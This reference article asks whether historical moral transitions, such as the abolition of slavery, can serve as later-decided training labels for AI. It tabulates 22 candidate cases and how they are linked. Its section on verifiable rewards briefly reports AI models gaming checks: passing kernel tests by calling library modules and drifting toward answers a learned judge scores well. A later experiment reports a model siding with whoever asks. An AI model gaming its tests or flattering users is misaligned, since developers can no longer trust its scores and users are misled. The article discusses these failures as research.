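# Are there enough independent moral changes in history to train AI on?

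## The idea of training AI on moral history

In 1750, Britain, France, Spain and Portugal all allowed slavery in their colonies, and few of their subjects objected in public. Today almost everyone condemns it. This is an example of a *moral transition*, which here means a lasting change in which a society comes to widely condemn a practice or exclusion it once widely accepted, or the reverse.

Some AI researchers hope to use moral transitions to train AI. Much of the recent training of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) relies on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and moral questions have no answers of that sort. But a moral question that was open in 1750, or that most people then got wrong by today's standards, may look settled now. Perhaps the later answer can be treated as the correct one in training. How far this approach can go depends on how many moral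 transitions there are, and on whether they happened independently or as parts of the same few larger changes.

### What a verifiable reward is

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is *verifiable* when it comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker for mathematics.

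In a coding task, a model might have to write a function that returns "true" for leap years and "false" for all others. The developer prepares four tests, which require "true" for 2024 and 2000 and "false" for 2023 and 1900. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version of the check, which copies the model's program and the tests into a temporary folder and runs them. It returns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four gets 1900 wrong and scores 0.0.

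Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, so a + b = 2(m + n), which is even. The model writes this argument in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only when each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier steps. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the whole proof and the reward is zero, so the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the proof convincing.

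*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers both kinds of check, along with wins and losses in games, under one training objective. Up to a change of sign, the algorithm tries to maximise

average of verify(y, y*) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where y is the model's answer, y* is the reference that the check uses (a known result, say, or a file of tests), and "verify" returns the score. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting.

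A program can pass these checks without doing what the developer intended. One that simply stores the four right answers passes the leap-year tests without containing the rule. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a real case in which models asked to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, passed the unit tests by calling ready-made modules from a standard library instead of writing the kernels. Formal verification can catch some of these failures. In the systems that *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) discusses, a solver checks a program's logic against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, but somebody still has to write the right specification. Developers can find and fix flaws in the checks, for instance by adding a test for the year 2100.

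The same training method doesn't work for the question "May one person own another?" The model can easily produce an answer y, but there is nothing to use as y* and no program to run as "verify". In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog treats this as the biggest part of the challenge in getting AI to do philosophy well, but also insists that people know plenty of things they cannot verify. So the question may still have an answer, even though the lack of an automatic check leaves a training algorithm with no signal to learn from.

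Developers can fill the gap with opinion. They can ask people to rate the model's moral answers, train a second model to imitate the raters, or let a model judge itself. But a learned judge only approximates correctness, so a model optimised against it drifts toward answers that score well without being correct. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* notes this problem even for code.

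*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on dilemmas from classical literature and rewarded it for winning a tournament of arguments that it judged itself. A logic solver confirmed that each dilemma contained a genuine conflict, but could not confirm which side was right. After training, the model gave firmer verdicts and held to them better when the experimenters changed the order of the material, but its moral judgement did not improve. It was no less inclined to side with whoever was asking, accepted the framing of a question more readily, and got worse at finding the point of a fable. This is one experiment on one small model, but the failure is what one would expect when the score measures how an argument sounds.

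### Letting later generations mark the answer

In a talk on language models trained only on old text, Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, names three places where an AI developer can get "gold standard" examples of good reasoning: living people, algorithms (the rules of a game settle who won), and historical data. Living people and algorithms have just come up short for morality. The third source suggests a procedure:

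1. Fix a date in the past, say 1750.
2. Give a model only what people knew at that date.
3. Ask it a moral question, such as whether slavery is permissible.
4. Score its answer against the verdict that later generations reached.

A *delayed label* is a later verdict used as the right answer for someone reasoning at an earlier date. It replaces y*.

The second step is hard. A *historical language model* is one trained, or further trained, on texts written before a chosen date, and the danger is *leakage*, where later knowledge or values reach a model that is supposed to know only the past. Evans thinks a little leakage is unavoidable, because what people preserve depends on what they care about. This could matter a good deal for slavery, since later generations had good reason to keep and reprint the early critics they admired. Too little text may also survive. *A Language Model from 1913*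 (2026) compares historical models, the earliest of which stops at 1875, so the 1750 example remains hypothetical for them. The step itself is possible, though. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants had to predict the moral verdicts of a model trained on English text from before 1930.

Evans had forecasting and invention in mind, such as a model with training data that ends in 1600 trying to arrive at Newton's laws. The researcher Carl Shulman made a broader suggestion in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Wiblin had asked how AI could help with abstract questions, where feedback is hard to get. Shulman proposed finding methods of reasoning that do well where answers can be known, then validating them on hard questions that have since been settled. For example, researchers could test whether a method given all the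 data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. If it could reach such conclusions without overwhelming evidence, people would have some reason to trust it on open questions.

Shulman's test cases came from science and technology. When Wiblin pressed him for an example of a moral controversy that AI might resolve, he chose historical ones because any current example would offend somebody. One was the divine right of kings, which rested on the claim that God had given monarchs a mandate. Another was the exclusion of women from professions. Its defenders argued that women did not want to enter, but Shulman pointed out that, if that were true, there would have been no reason to bar them. Both examples help the proposal because they suggest that moral positions often come with claims of fact or logic, which can be wrong like any other such claims. A model in 1750 might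 make some progress on slavery just by identifying which factual claims its defenders needed and how poor the evidence for them was. However, Shulman did not propose scoring models against a table of moral verdicts, which requires a further assumption.

### Whether the later verdict is the right one

The fourth step assumes that later generations were right. The experiments in *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rely on the same assumption, since they score models by how close they are to the values of later centuries. Hardly anyone will object in the case of slavery, but there is a serious alternative explanation for why later values in general look better to us, which is that they are closer to our own.

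Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) describes a speaker who points out that if people measure progress by distance from their present values, a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, will look like progress too. For example, suppose a society's attitude on some issue is a number that moves up or down by 0.1 at random each century. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance covered grows only with the square root of the time. The attitude would typically have been about 0.3 away from today's value nine centuries ago, 0.2 away four centuries ago and 0.1 away one century ago. A plot of those distances would show a long, steady approach to the present, even though the changes had no overall direction.

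Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes how one could tell whether societies tend toward the best values or drift at random. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. Suppose there is a best value on a scale, say +0.8 for racial equality. If societies tend toward it, cultures that start near +0.8 should stay near it or come back after straying, and cultures that start at −0.6 should climb toward it with some relapses. If values drift at random, no position should be hard to leave and trends should run both ways. A proper test would need a survey of many cultures over centuries or millennia, and Schwitzgebel only outlines one.

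Even a clear trend would not settle the main dispute, which is over what explains it. Huemer (2016), in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics*, holds that values have become more liberal across human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Hopster (2020) accepts that there has been a shift but explains it without moral facts: economies and technologies converged, people drew lessons from history and made their views more consistent, and globalising societies needed norms that helped them cooperate. Historians can at least look for Hopster's causes independently, whereas it is unclear how a view's correctness would help it spread unless people could somehow detect it.

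Holden Karnofsky takes a position in between on his blog Cold Takes. He doubts that morality is objective but still cares what he would think after more learning and reflection, and he is willing to speak of moral progress in that sense. On this view, a later verdict has some authority if people reached it by learning and reflecting, and much less if they adopted it because a conqueror imposed it or the old practice became unprofitable.

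These disagreements change what a high score would mean. If Huemer is right, a model that reaches the later verdict from the texts of 1750 may have tracked a moral truth. If Hopster is right, it may only have predicted what a richer and more connected society would believe, which is impressive but a different skill. If values wandered at random, nothing in the texts of 1750 pointed to the later verdict, and a model could score well only by luck or through leakage of later information.

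### The cases are few, and they are linked

Even if every moral verdict used to train an AI is correct, including that slavery was wrong and that women should have had the vote, the number of verdicts still matters. An AI would learn little from a handful of verdicts, and even less if they all illustrated the same lesson.

Shulman raised this difficulty himself. A developer can generate millions of independent games of Go to train on, but there is only one world history, and "a lot of the world is correlated", as he told 80,000 Hours. He compared the problem to macroeconomics, where forecasters would need billions of separate planets to learn from but have only one integrated global economy. Links between questions make the problem worse. If a developer fine-tunes a model until it correctly predicts quantum mechanics, asking it whether nuclear weapons exist is no longer a fair test, because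 the earlier training reveals part of the answer.

In the moral version, a developer rewards a model for condemning slavery from the standpoint of 1750, then asks it about serfdom. If the model condemns serfdom too, it may have reasoned well about serfs, or it may have learned a *shortcut rule*, such as "extend rights to more groups", that gets the known cases right without the reasoning the test was meant to detect. A list made up only of moral transitions also allows an even cruder shortcut, "side against custom", because every item on it is by definition a case where people abandoned a custom.

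How much all this matters depends on how the developers use the score. In *training*, they use it to change the model. If the model defends slavery after reading its 1750 library, it scores zero, and the algorithm adjusts it until it condemns slavery. The developers then can't use slavery to test whether the model would have reached that conclusion on its own. Training also demands the most from the data, because any new ability has to come from it. Shulman allowed that fine-tuning on a few independent points might direct a model's existing intelligence very well to the task, but he did not think it could build the basic abilities as training on millions of games can.

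In *selection*, the developers leave each model as it is and choose among several finished models or methods by their scores. Suppose they have a hundred methods and five historical cases, including slavery, and the later verdict went against custom every time. If a separate coin flip determines each method's answer in each case, about three of the hundred will get all five right. If a single coin flip determines whether a method always sides with custom or always against it, about fifty will get all five right, and adding another forty-five cases of the same kind would not eliminate any of them.

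In *evaluation*, developers ask the model about slavery in 1750 and record the answer, without altering the model or choosing it over another. Shulman thought that withholding later data was certainly a way to measure abilities that are otherwise hard to distinguish, but he had doubts about using it for training. Even one case is useful for evaluation. Developers would want to know if a model given the arguments available in 1750 sided with the slaveholders. They would learn less if it condemned slavery, because they couldn't tell from that one answer whether it had followed an argument or a shortcut.

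## How many moral transitions are well documented

No institution keeps a list of moral transitions. Philosophers and psychologists who write about moral change pick their own examples. In *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues suspect a selection bias, since writers seem to approve of nearly all the changes they pick, and suggest a more systematic study of moral revolutions through history. Anyone who wants to train or test a model on such cases needs at least a rough version of that study, and the number of cases will depend on what qualifies as one and on when two changes count as the same case.

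### What qualifies as a case

A moral transition can supply a usable delayed label if it meets four conditions:

- Most people in some society accepted the practice beforehand, or condemned it if the change ran toward acceptance.
- People argued about it in writing before the change.
- The new verdict lasted.
- Writings survive from more than the winning side.

It is hard to check whether most people accepted a practice before the 1930s, when opinion polling began in earnest. For 1750, historians have to infer what people thought from laws, sermons and what people did openly, and they can get it wrong. Robert Baker's book *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019) includes the change in American medicine from doctors deciding for their patients to patients deciding for themselves. Bioethicists had assumed that doctors were paternalists for millennia. McCullough disputes this in a review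 of the book, citing medical writers of 1772 and 1803 who thought doctors had a duty to give patients bad news and complained mainly about how unpleasant this was for the doctor. If he is right, the evidence that medical paternalism was once widely accepted is much weaker than it looks.

Requiring a written debate rules out many changes that people call moral progress. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) separates "narrow" progress, in which moral attitudes change, from "wide" progress such as falling child mortality, which matters morally but doesn't obviously come from a change of attitude. Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* discusses harder examples, such as the Roman emperor Caracalla's extension of citizenship in 212 to all free adult men in Roman territory. Some historians think he only wanted more taxes, more soldiers and less unrest. If they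 are right, the change was moral progress only in a weak sense, because nobody had to exercise moral judgement to bring it about.

Homicide poses a similar problem. European murder rates have fallen roughly fiftyfold since 1450, perhaps because kings enforced the law and trade rewarded people for getting along with strangers. Buchanan and Powell still count this as moral progress, since many people now seem to have internalised a norm against killing. Whether or not they are right, homicide is a poor case for an AI developer, because medieval courts already punished murder. A model placed in 1450 could get today's answer to "Is murder wrong?" by following custom.

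Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, object that this outlook is too intellectual, and see no reason to count a social change as moral progress only if it came from explicit reasoning. They may well be right about progress, but a test of moral reasoning has a narrower purpose and requires arguments that a model placed before the change can weigh. Such arguments often came early. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses that people condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery on moral grounds long before anyone's behaviour changed.

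How long a verdict has to last is a choice. Klenk and colleagues find that writers on moral revolutions generally don't discuss duration. Thirty years is a reasonable minimum, because by then a generation has grown up under the new norm. Society must keep condemning the practice for that long, but the practice itself may survive. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, points out that slavery, child labour and anti-gay hatred all persist around the world. A verdict can weaken too. Buchanan and Powell argue that gains in inclusion can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have.

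Laws are a convenient way to date a moral change, and both Appiah and the philosopher Cecilie Eriksen think moral revolutions often show up in them, but a law can come centuries before the change itself. European rulers were legislating against duels in the Middle Ages, yet gentlemen went on fighting them with their peers' approval into the nineteenth century. A law can also come after the change, as in the many European countries that stopped executing people well before they repealed the death penalty.

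Finally, writings must survive from more than the winning side. If only the reformers' pamphlets survive, a model that reaches the reformers' conclusion may just be repeating the view in its training data.

### The published lists

Five published lists give a fair sample of the examples that writers cite. Appiah's *The Honor Code* has four. The publisher, W. W. Norton (2011), describes three of them as the end of the duel in aristocratic England, the struggles over footbinding in nineteenth-century China, and the uprising of ordinary people against Atlantic slavery. Publishers Weekly's review calls the fourth, honour killing in Pakistan, an ongoing practice, so it has no later verdict to use as a label.

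Smith's *Function and Truth in Ethics* lists the five moral transitions in Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project*. Two are old and abstract. In one, eye-for-an-eye retribution had allowed someone other than the wrongdoer to be punished, but people came to insist that the wrongdoer bear the punishment. In the other, ideas of wrongdoing moved away from lost honour and toward harm to the common good. The other three transitions are the end of slavery, legal and political rights for women, and the partial acceptance of homosexuality.

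Buchanan and Powell list ten developments:

- the decline of slavery
- less racial and ethnic discrimination
- political rights for all adults
- equal rights for women
- better treatment of some animals
- an end to the cruellest punishments
- the rule of law
- falling homicide
- international norms against aggressive war, apartheid and colonialism
- freedom of religion and expression

The longest list is in the psychologist Steven Pinker's lecture *A History of Violence* (2011), which covers judicial torture, witch hunts, religious persecution, duelling, blood sports, debtors' prisons, slavery, lynching, spanking, the criminalisation of homosexuality and more. The preface to his book *The Better Angels of our Nature* explains why the list is so broad. Pinker is looking for a general decline in violence, and he allows that its causes may be prosaic ones such as technology, commerce or better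 government. Several of his trends, including those in war deaths, are therefore not changes in moral judgement.

Baker's list differs from the others. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020) takes four practices from his book that people stopped objecting to: dissecting the dead, women urinating in public, a gentleman's refusal to defend his honour by duelling, and homosexuality. As McCullough describes it, the book treats gay rights, dissection, abortion and patient autonomy as revolutions, in which dissidents set out to replace a basic moral outlook. It classes American campaigns against duelling as only a reform, because they left the underlying outlook in place, and the fading stigma on children born outside marriage as "drift", which nobody set out to cause. Drift does not meet the condition that a transition include a written debate.

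No case appears on all five lists. Slavery is on four, missing only from Baker's main examples. Duelling is on Appiah's, Pinker's and Baker's, though Baker writes about America and Appiah about England. Homosexuality is on Kitcher's, Pinker's and Baker's. Women's rights are on three, but Pinker measures them largely by falling rates of rape and domestic violence, while Kitcher means legal and political rights. Footbinding is only on Appiah's list, and dissection is only on Baker's.

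The agreement on slavery is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be, because these authors read one another. Buchanan and Powell cite Pinker on homicide and Appiah on honour. Brownstein and Kelly describe their examples as "putatively uncontroversial". Training labels should be uncontroversial, but authors who choose examples this way are likely to pass over cases their readers would dispute.

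### Twenty-two candidates

The table draws on these lists and adds a few practices that they miss or mention only in passing, such as serfdom and lending at interest. Each row covers one place, or a small group of places, where the change is comparatively easy to follow. The dates run roughly from the start of organised or published argument to the decisive change. The grades are this reference's own. "Strong" means the case meets all four conditions and both sides left substantial writings. "Fair" means an important group left little writing, and "thin" means there is no usable record of a debate. "Disputed" cases are well documented but fail or nearly fail some other condition.

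| Practice | Place and dates | What changed | Quality of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladiatorial combat | Roman Empire, 4th–5th century | Emperors restricted the fights, which then died out | Thin: Christian critics wrote much of what survives |
| Human sacrifice | Central Mexico, 1520s | Spanish conquerors suppressed it | Thin: Spanish friars and their converts wrote most accounts |
| Execution of heretics | Western Europe, 1554–1826 | States stopped killing people for their beliefs | Strong: theologians on both sides printed their arguments |
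| Witch trials | Western and central Europe, 1560s–1780s | Courts stopped prosecuting witchcraft | Fair: the accused speak mostly through confessions |
| Lending at interest | Western Europe, 1540s–1850s | A sin became ordinary business | Strong: clergy, merchants and lawmakers all wrote |
| Judicial torture | Prussia, Austria and France, 1740–1788 | Courts stopped using torture to get confessions | Fair: jurists published, but victims appear mainly in court files |
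| Slavery | Britain and its colonies, 1787–1838 | Parliament ended the slave trade, then slavery | Strong: planters, campaigners and formerly enslaved people published |
| Hanging for lesser crimes | England, 1808–1861 | Capital offences fell from 222 to four | Strong: parliamentary debates give both sides |
| Duelling | Britain, 1770s–1850s | Gentlemen came to see duels as absurd | Strong: critics published tracts, and defenders codes of honour |
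| Cruelty to animals | Britain, 1800–1835 | Parliament protected cattle, then banned baiting and cockfights | Strong: members of Parliament defended bull-baiting on the record |
| Widow burning | Bengal, 1818–1832 | The colonial government banned it | Fair: Hindu men argued both sides, but widows left almost nothing |
| Dissection | Britain, 1828–1832 | Medical schools gained legal use of unclaimed bodies | Fair: the poor, whose bodies the schools used, wrote little |
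| Serfdom | Russia, 1790–1861 | The tsar freed the serfs | Fair: landowners wrote a great deal, serfs little |
| Child labour | Britain, 1830s–1870s | Parliament limited work in mines and factories | Strong: official inquiries questioned employers and children |
| Exclusion of women from voting | Britain, 1866–1928 | Women won the vote on equal terms | Strong: women organised on both sides |
| Footbinding | China, 1870s–1930s | Families stopped binding daughters' feet | Fair: reformers and missionaries wrote most of the record |
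| Colonial rule | British and French empires, 1900s–1970s | Ruling other peoples lost its legitimacy | Strong: officials, settlers and nationalists all wrote |
| Legal racial segregation | United States and South Africa, 1940s–1990s | Governments repealed the laws | Strong: both sides left speeches, cases and journalism |
| Criminalisation of homosexuality | England and Wales, 1950s–2010s | Parliament legalised sex between men, then same-sex marriage | Strong, although gay men who spoke openly before 1967 risked prison |
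| Beating of children | Sweden, 1950s–1979 | Parliament banned it, even by parents | Strong: official papers and opinion surveys |
| Death penalty for murder | Western Europe, 1940s–1990s | Governments abolished it | Disputed: large minorities still support it |
| Medical paternalism | United States, 1950s–1980s | Patients gained the right to decide | Disputed: historians disagree about the earlier norm |

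Pinker defines judicial torture as torture used as punishment, whereas legal historians usually mean torture used to extract confessions or evidence. His timeline of abolitions runs from 1625 to 1850, and in a talk transcribed on Amara he puts the main wave in the second half of the eighteenth century, so the dates are much the same under either definition.

Witch trials are an unusual moral case because much of the disagreement was about facts. People who believed that witches killed children had a reason to punish them, and courts lost that reason once educated people stopped believing in the killings. A model could come to reject witch trials without changing any moral principle.

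People stopped condemning lending at interest, dissection and homosexuality, the opposite of what happened with slavery. Brownstein and Kelly call such changes "de-moralization" and give masturbation as an example. These cases are useful because a model that condemns whatever practice it is asked about will fail on them. But a model that always sides with the critics of current custom will pass, so a developer also needs cases in which the critics turned out to be wrong.

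### Reforms that failed or that later generations condemned

Prohibition is the best-known failed reform. American campaigners spent decades arguing that alcohol ruined families. A constitutional amendment banned its manufacture and sale in 1920, and another repealed the ban in 1933. Prohibition isn't a moral transition because the verdict didn't last, but it can still provide a label if we ask a model placed in 1919 whether the country should ban alcohol. That label is ambiguous, though. Many Americans gave up on the law because it was impossible to enforce and enriched criminals, and they could still have thought drinking was wrong.

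Eugenics is a clearer example. In 1907 Indiana passed the first American law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit to have children. About thirty states eventually had such laws, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927, and officials sterilised more than 60,000 people. Many supporters were doctors, scientists and social reformers who considered themselves enlightened. Today almost everyone condemns what they did. Whether the right answer agrees with custom therefore depends on the starting date. A model should have rejected compulsory sterilisation in both 1906 and 1930, but this would have meant keeping the existing custom in 1906 and opposing it in 1930 in a state that routinely sterilised people.

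Two further examples began as humane projects. In 1829 Pennsylvania opened a penitentiary that kept prisoners alone in their cells, hoping they would reflect and repent. Its backers saw this as kinder than flogging and hanging. Charles Dickens visited in 1842 and thought it worse than any torture of the body, and the state formally abandoned the system in 1913. In Canada, from the 1880s, the government and churches took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools, which supporters presented as education and uplift. The prime minister apologised for the schools in 2008.

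Klenk and colleagues report a more extreme case from Baker, who treats the medical ethics of Nazi Germany as a moral revolution, but a bad one because it didn't help people cooperate. They note that this is the exception among the examples philosophers use. Bad examples are rare partly because of how the term is defined. Nigel Pleasants, another philosopher they discuss, thinks the idea of a moral revolution already includes progress, so a collection of cases that follows his definition would exclude bad ones.

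A reform can also fail at the time and win later. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Abortion in the United States has changed direction more often. In Baker's account, as McCullough summarises it, most people tolerated abortion before "quickening" (the first movements a woman feels) until nineteenth-century doctors campaigned to make it a crime. Feminists then won a constitutional right to it in 1973. McCullough complains that Baker stopped too soon, because the Supreme Court weakened that right in 1992, and in 2022 the Court removed it altogether. France's 1794 decree has a clear delayed label, but abortion has none because Americans still disagree about it.

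A test that includes only successful reforms can give the worse model a higher score. Suppose a developer has 20 successful reforms and four that later generations condemned. Model A backs every reform. Model B weighs the arguments, and judges 17 of the successes and three of the failures correctly. On the successes alone, A scores 20 and B scores 17. If the developer instead averages each model's success rate on the two groups, A gets 50 per cent (100 and 0) and B gets 80 per cent (85 and 75). However, four failures are too few to give much confidence in the result, because a model that guessed at random would get all four right one time in sixteen.

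There are probably more failures among proposed reforms that were never widely adopted. Robert Owen, the Welsh mill owner, campaigned against child labour in British factories. In 1826, at the community he had founded in Indiana, he also denounced private property, organised religion and marriage as the great evils oppressing mankind. Later generations agreed with him about child labour, but most people still accept property, religion and marriage. A model would have to distinguish between his proposals, not just recognise that he was a reformer. Historians of moral progress have little reason to collect proposals that failed. It also isn't always clear that a custom is right because it has survived. Most campaigners against eating meat, for example, haven't taken centuries of failure as proof that they are wrong.

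### Gaps in the written record

Only five of the 22 candidates have arguments or events that begin before 1700, and those five include the two with thin records. This is partly because of printing. According to Pinker, the efficiency of book production rose 25-fold by 1700, the number of books published each year in western Europe then grew exponentially, and by the eighteenth century a majority of men in England could read. People surely had moral disagreements before then, but they wrote down far fewer of them, and far less of that writing survives.

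Pinker, writing about atrocities, uses the term "historical myopia" for the general problem that there is more information about events closer to the present. He quotes the genocide scholars Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn, who say that ancient writers often left no account of what happened to the people of a destroyed city because their fate was "simply too unimportant". Similarly, if a society stopped doing something cruel to people whom nobody thought worth writing about, there may be no record of the practice, the arguments about it or its end.

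The surviving texts are not a random sample either. Aristotle, defending slavery in the *Politics*, mentions people who thought it was contrary to nature and rested on force. He doesn't name them, and almost nothing they wrote survives. A model trained on Greek texts would therefore learn the arguments against slavery mainly from Aristotle, who rejected them. In China, the emperor Wang Mang banned the slave trade in AD 9 and withdrew the ban three years later. Most of what historians know about him comes from a history written under the dynasty that overthrew him. It is hard to tell from the surviving texts whether he was an early abolitionist or a ruler trying to weaken rich landowners.

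The record is also geographically narrow, with eight of the 22 rows about Britain or England alone. This partly reflects real strengths of the British record, such as published parliamentary debates and a large and fairly free press, and partly the habits of authors who write in English. Apart from the nationalists in the row on colonial rule, the only cases from outside Europe and the states that Europeans founded or ruled as settlers are from Mexico, Bengal and China. In all three, Europeans or missionaries contributed to the change and wrote much of the record. Societies without writing have no cases of their own. Historians who read Arabic, Persian, Chinese or Japanese sources could no doubt add more cases, but a developer would also need enough text from the period to show a model what people then knew.

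Even in Britain, the people with the most at stake often left the fewest written records. Formerly enslaved authors such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his autobiography in 1789, were exceptions among hundreds of thousands of enslaved people. The women subjected to footbinding and widow burning left almost no accounts of their own. A model trained only on the surviving texts may therefore learn the debate as literate men conducted it, which is a serious limitation when later generations concluded that these men had overlooked some of the people affected.

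### Three ways to count

The number of moral transitions depends heavily on the rule for telling cases apart. The abolition of slavery is one case if each practice counts once, but it could be nearly two hundred if each country counts separately, since Pinker notes that slavery is now illegal everywhere. The last countries to abolish it were Saudi Arabia (1962) and Mauritania (1980, by his dating). If cases are grouped by principle, abolition is only part of a larger case, because the objection that nobody should be another person's property also covers much of serfdom.

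Counting by practice gives a range of 12 to 30 transitions. Twelve rows of the table have a strong record, and adding the six fair and two disputed ones gives 20. The table leaves out other candidates, such as debtors' prisons, military flogging, lynching and bans on contraception, and a patient historian might find ten more with tolerable records. Some of the boundaries are arbitrary. Buchanan and Powell put aggressive war, apartheid and colonialism in a single entry, and one could split British slavery into the trade, which Parliament ended in 1807, and slavery itself, which it voted to end in 1833.

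**By practice and country.** A law in another country adds a case only if people there debated the question themselves. The Swiss did so over women's suffrage. Male voters rejected it by about two to one in 1959 and accepted it by about two to one in 1971, after a public debate with its own arguments. Many states that became independent after 1945 gave women and men the vote together in their first constitution, so they had no earlier national custom to overturn. At a guess, each of the 12 to 30 practices had a well-documented debate in five to 15 countries, which gives 60 (12 × 5) to 450 (30 × 15) cases. Opinion surveys and word counts could divide these cases further.

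**By underlying principle.** The 20 usable rows reduce to about seven ideas:

- equal legal standing (slavery, serfdom, segregation, colonial rule, votes for women)
- limits on cruelty to people (torture, hanging for lesser crimes, the death penalty, child labour, the beating of children, widow burning, footbinding)
- limits on cruelty to animals
- freedom in belief and private life (heresy, homosexuality, medical decisions)
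- the rejection of honour as a reason to kill (duelling)
- the end of taboos that protected nobody (lending at interest and, more doubtfully, dissection)
- punishment only for things people can actually have done (witchcraft)

Someone else could easily sort them differently. The coarsest sorting leaves one principle, which is to extend altruistic concern to people who had been excluded from it. Smith describes all of Kitcher's examples this way, and with some stretching the description also fits most of the table.

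The following ranges are this reference's own tally, not a published count. They cover only moral transitions, so the four fairly clear failures above (Prohibition, eugenic sterilisation, the solitary penitentiary and the residential schools) could be added to them. They do not account for people, ideas or causes that the cases share.

| Counting rule | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| By practice | 12 | 30 |
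| By practice and country | 60 | 450 |
| By underlying principle | 1 | 7 |

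## How far the transitions share people, ideas and causes

If we count by practice, the end of British slavery and the protection of animals in Britain are two cases, although some of the same men worked for both. In June 1824 the politician Thomas Fowell Buxton chaired the meeting that founded the future RSPCA, Britain's main society against cruelty to animals. William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign in Parliament against the slave trade, was there too. Buxton was by then leading the campaign against slavery itself. He also pressed the government to stop widow burning in India and spoke against hanging people for lesser crimes. Buxton therefore had a part in four of the 22 candidates, and a model trained on those four verdicts would partly learn what his circle thought.

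A *lineage* here means a group of moral transitions that share people, texts, organisations or coercion. The fewer lineages there are, the less an AI can learn from a long list of transitions.

### Shared people and shared books

The Quakers, a small Protestant group that rejects war, connect several of the cases. They had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas, but they turned against slavery before other churches did. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains why in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Quakers had no fixed creed and no hierarchy that could silence dissenters, and they already disliked violence and felt uneasy about wealth. Giving up slaves became a test of whether someone was a proper Quaker. Around the time of the American Revolution, they began to press outsiders to oppose slavery too.

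Philadelphia Quakers led the founding of the world's first antislavery society in 1775, according to The New York Review of Books. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee against the slave trade in 1787 were also Quakers. The French journalist Jacques Pierre Brissot met the London campaigners and then started a similar society in Paris.

In 1840 abolitionists at the World Anti-Slavery Convention in London voted not to seat the women delegates. Lucretia Mott, a Quaker minister from Philadelphia, met Elizabeth Cady Stanton there, and eight years later they helped organise the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York. Stanton's later account probably overstated how directly the London meeting led to Seneca Falls. The British suffrage campaign has a similar connection through Anne Knight, a Quaker abolitionist who was also at the 1840 meeting and is often credited with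 the first British leaflet on votes for women, from about 1847.

Brown told 80,000 Hours that women's rights in the nineteenth century came "directly out of the campaign against slavery", although he thinks there would have been some movement toward equality without it. He also thinks that disgust at whipping on plantations helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. Child labour reform was also linked to abolition. Richard Oastler, an abolitionist, set off the campaign for shorter factory hours in 1830 with a newspaper letter that compared the mill children of Yorkshire to slaves.

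Books connect cases that had no campaigners in common. Soon after 1700 the German jurist Christian Thomasius attacked both witch trials and judicial torture. In 1764 the Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria argued against torture and the death penalty in *On Crimes and Punishments*, which reformers across Europe read. One of them was the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who is probably connected with more of the 22 candidates than anyone else. He defended lending at interest in 1787. In 1789 he argued that the treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer, in a footnote that compares their position with that of slaves. He wanted fewer hangings, and he left his body for dissection in 1832. Around 1785 he wrote an essay in favour of legalising sex between men, but it first appeared in print in 1978, eleven years after Parliament changed the law for England and Wales, so it can't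 have caused the reform. His published ideas may have contributed, though, through John Stuart Mill and the twentieth-century lawyers who read both men.

People can get one case right and a linked case wrong. Wilberforce thought it unsuitable for women to go from house to house collecting antislavery petitions. Brown points out that almost all European opponents of slavery still believed in racial inferiority in some form, so the argument against segregation had to be won separately. By later standards, John Calvin was right to defend lending at interest in 1545 but badly wrong to defend the execution of a heretic in 1554.

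The same networks also backed reforms that later generations rejected. Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia doctor, wrote against slavery in 1773 and later against the death penalty. He was an early campaigner against distilled liquor and helped found the prison society that promoted solitary confinement. Adding Prohibition and the solitary penitentiary to a test therefore makes it somewhat harder for a model to pass by backing every reform, but these cases are still historically connected to the others.

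### Abolition by treaty and gunboat

Many governments abolished slavery under pressure from a stronger one, so the bans in different countries are not all independent. After 1815 Britain paid Spain and Portugal to restrict their slave trades, signed treaties that let the Royal Navy search foreign ships, and kept a squadron off West Africa. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade within months. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos and drove out its king.

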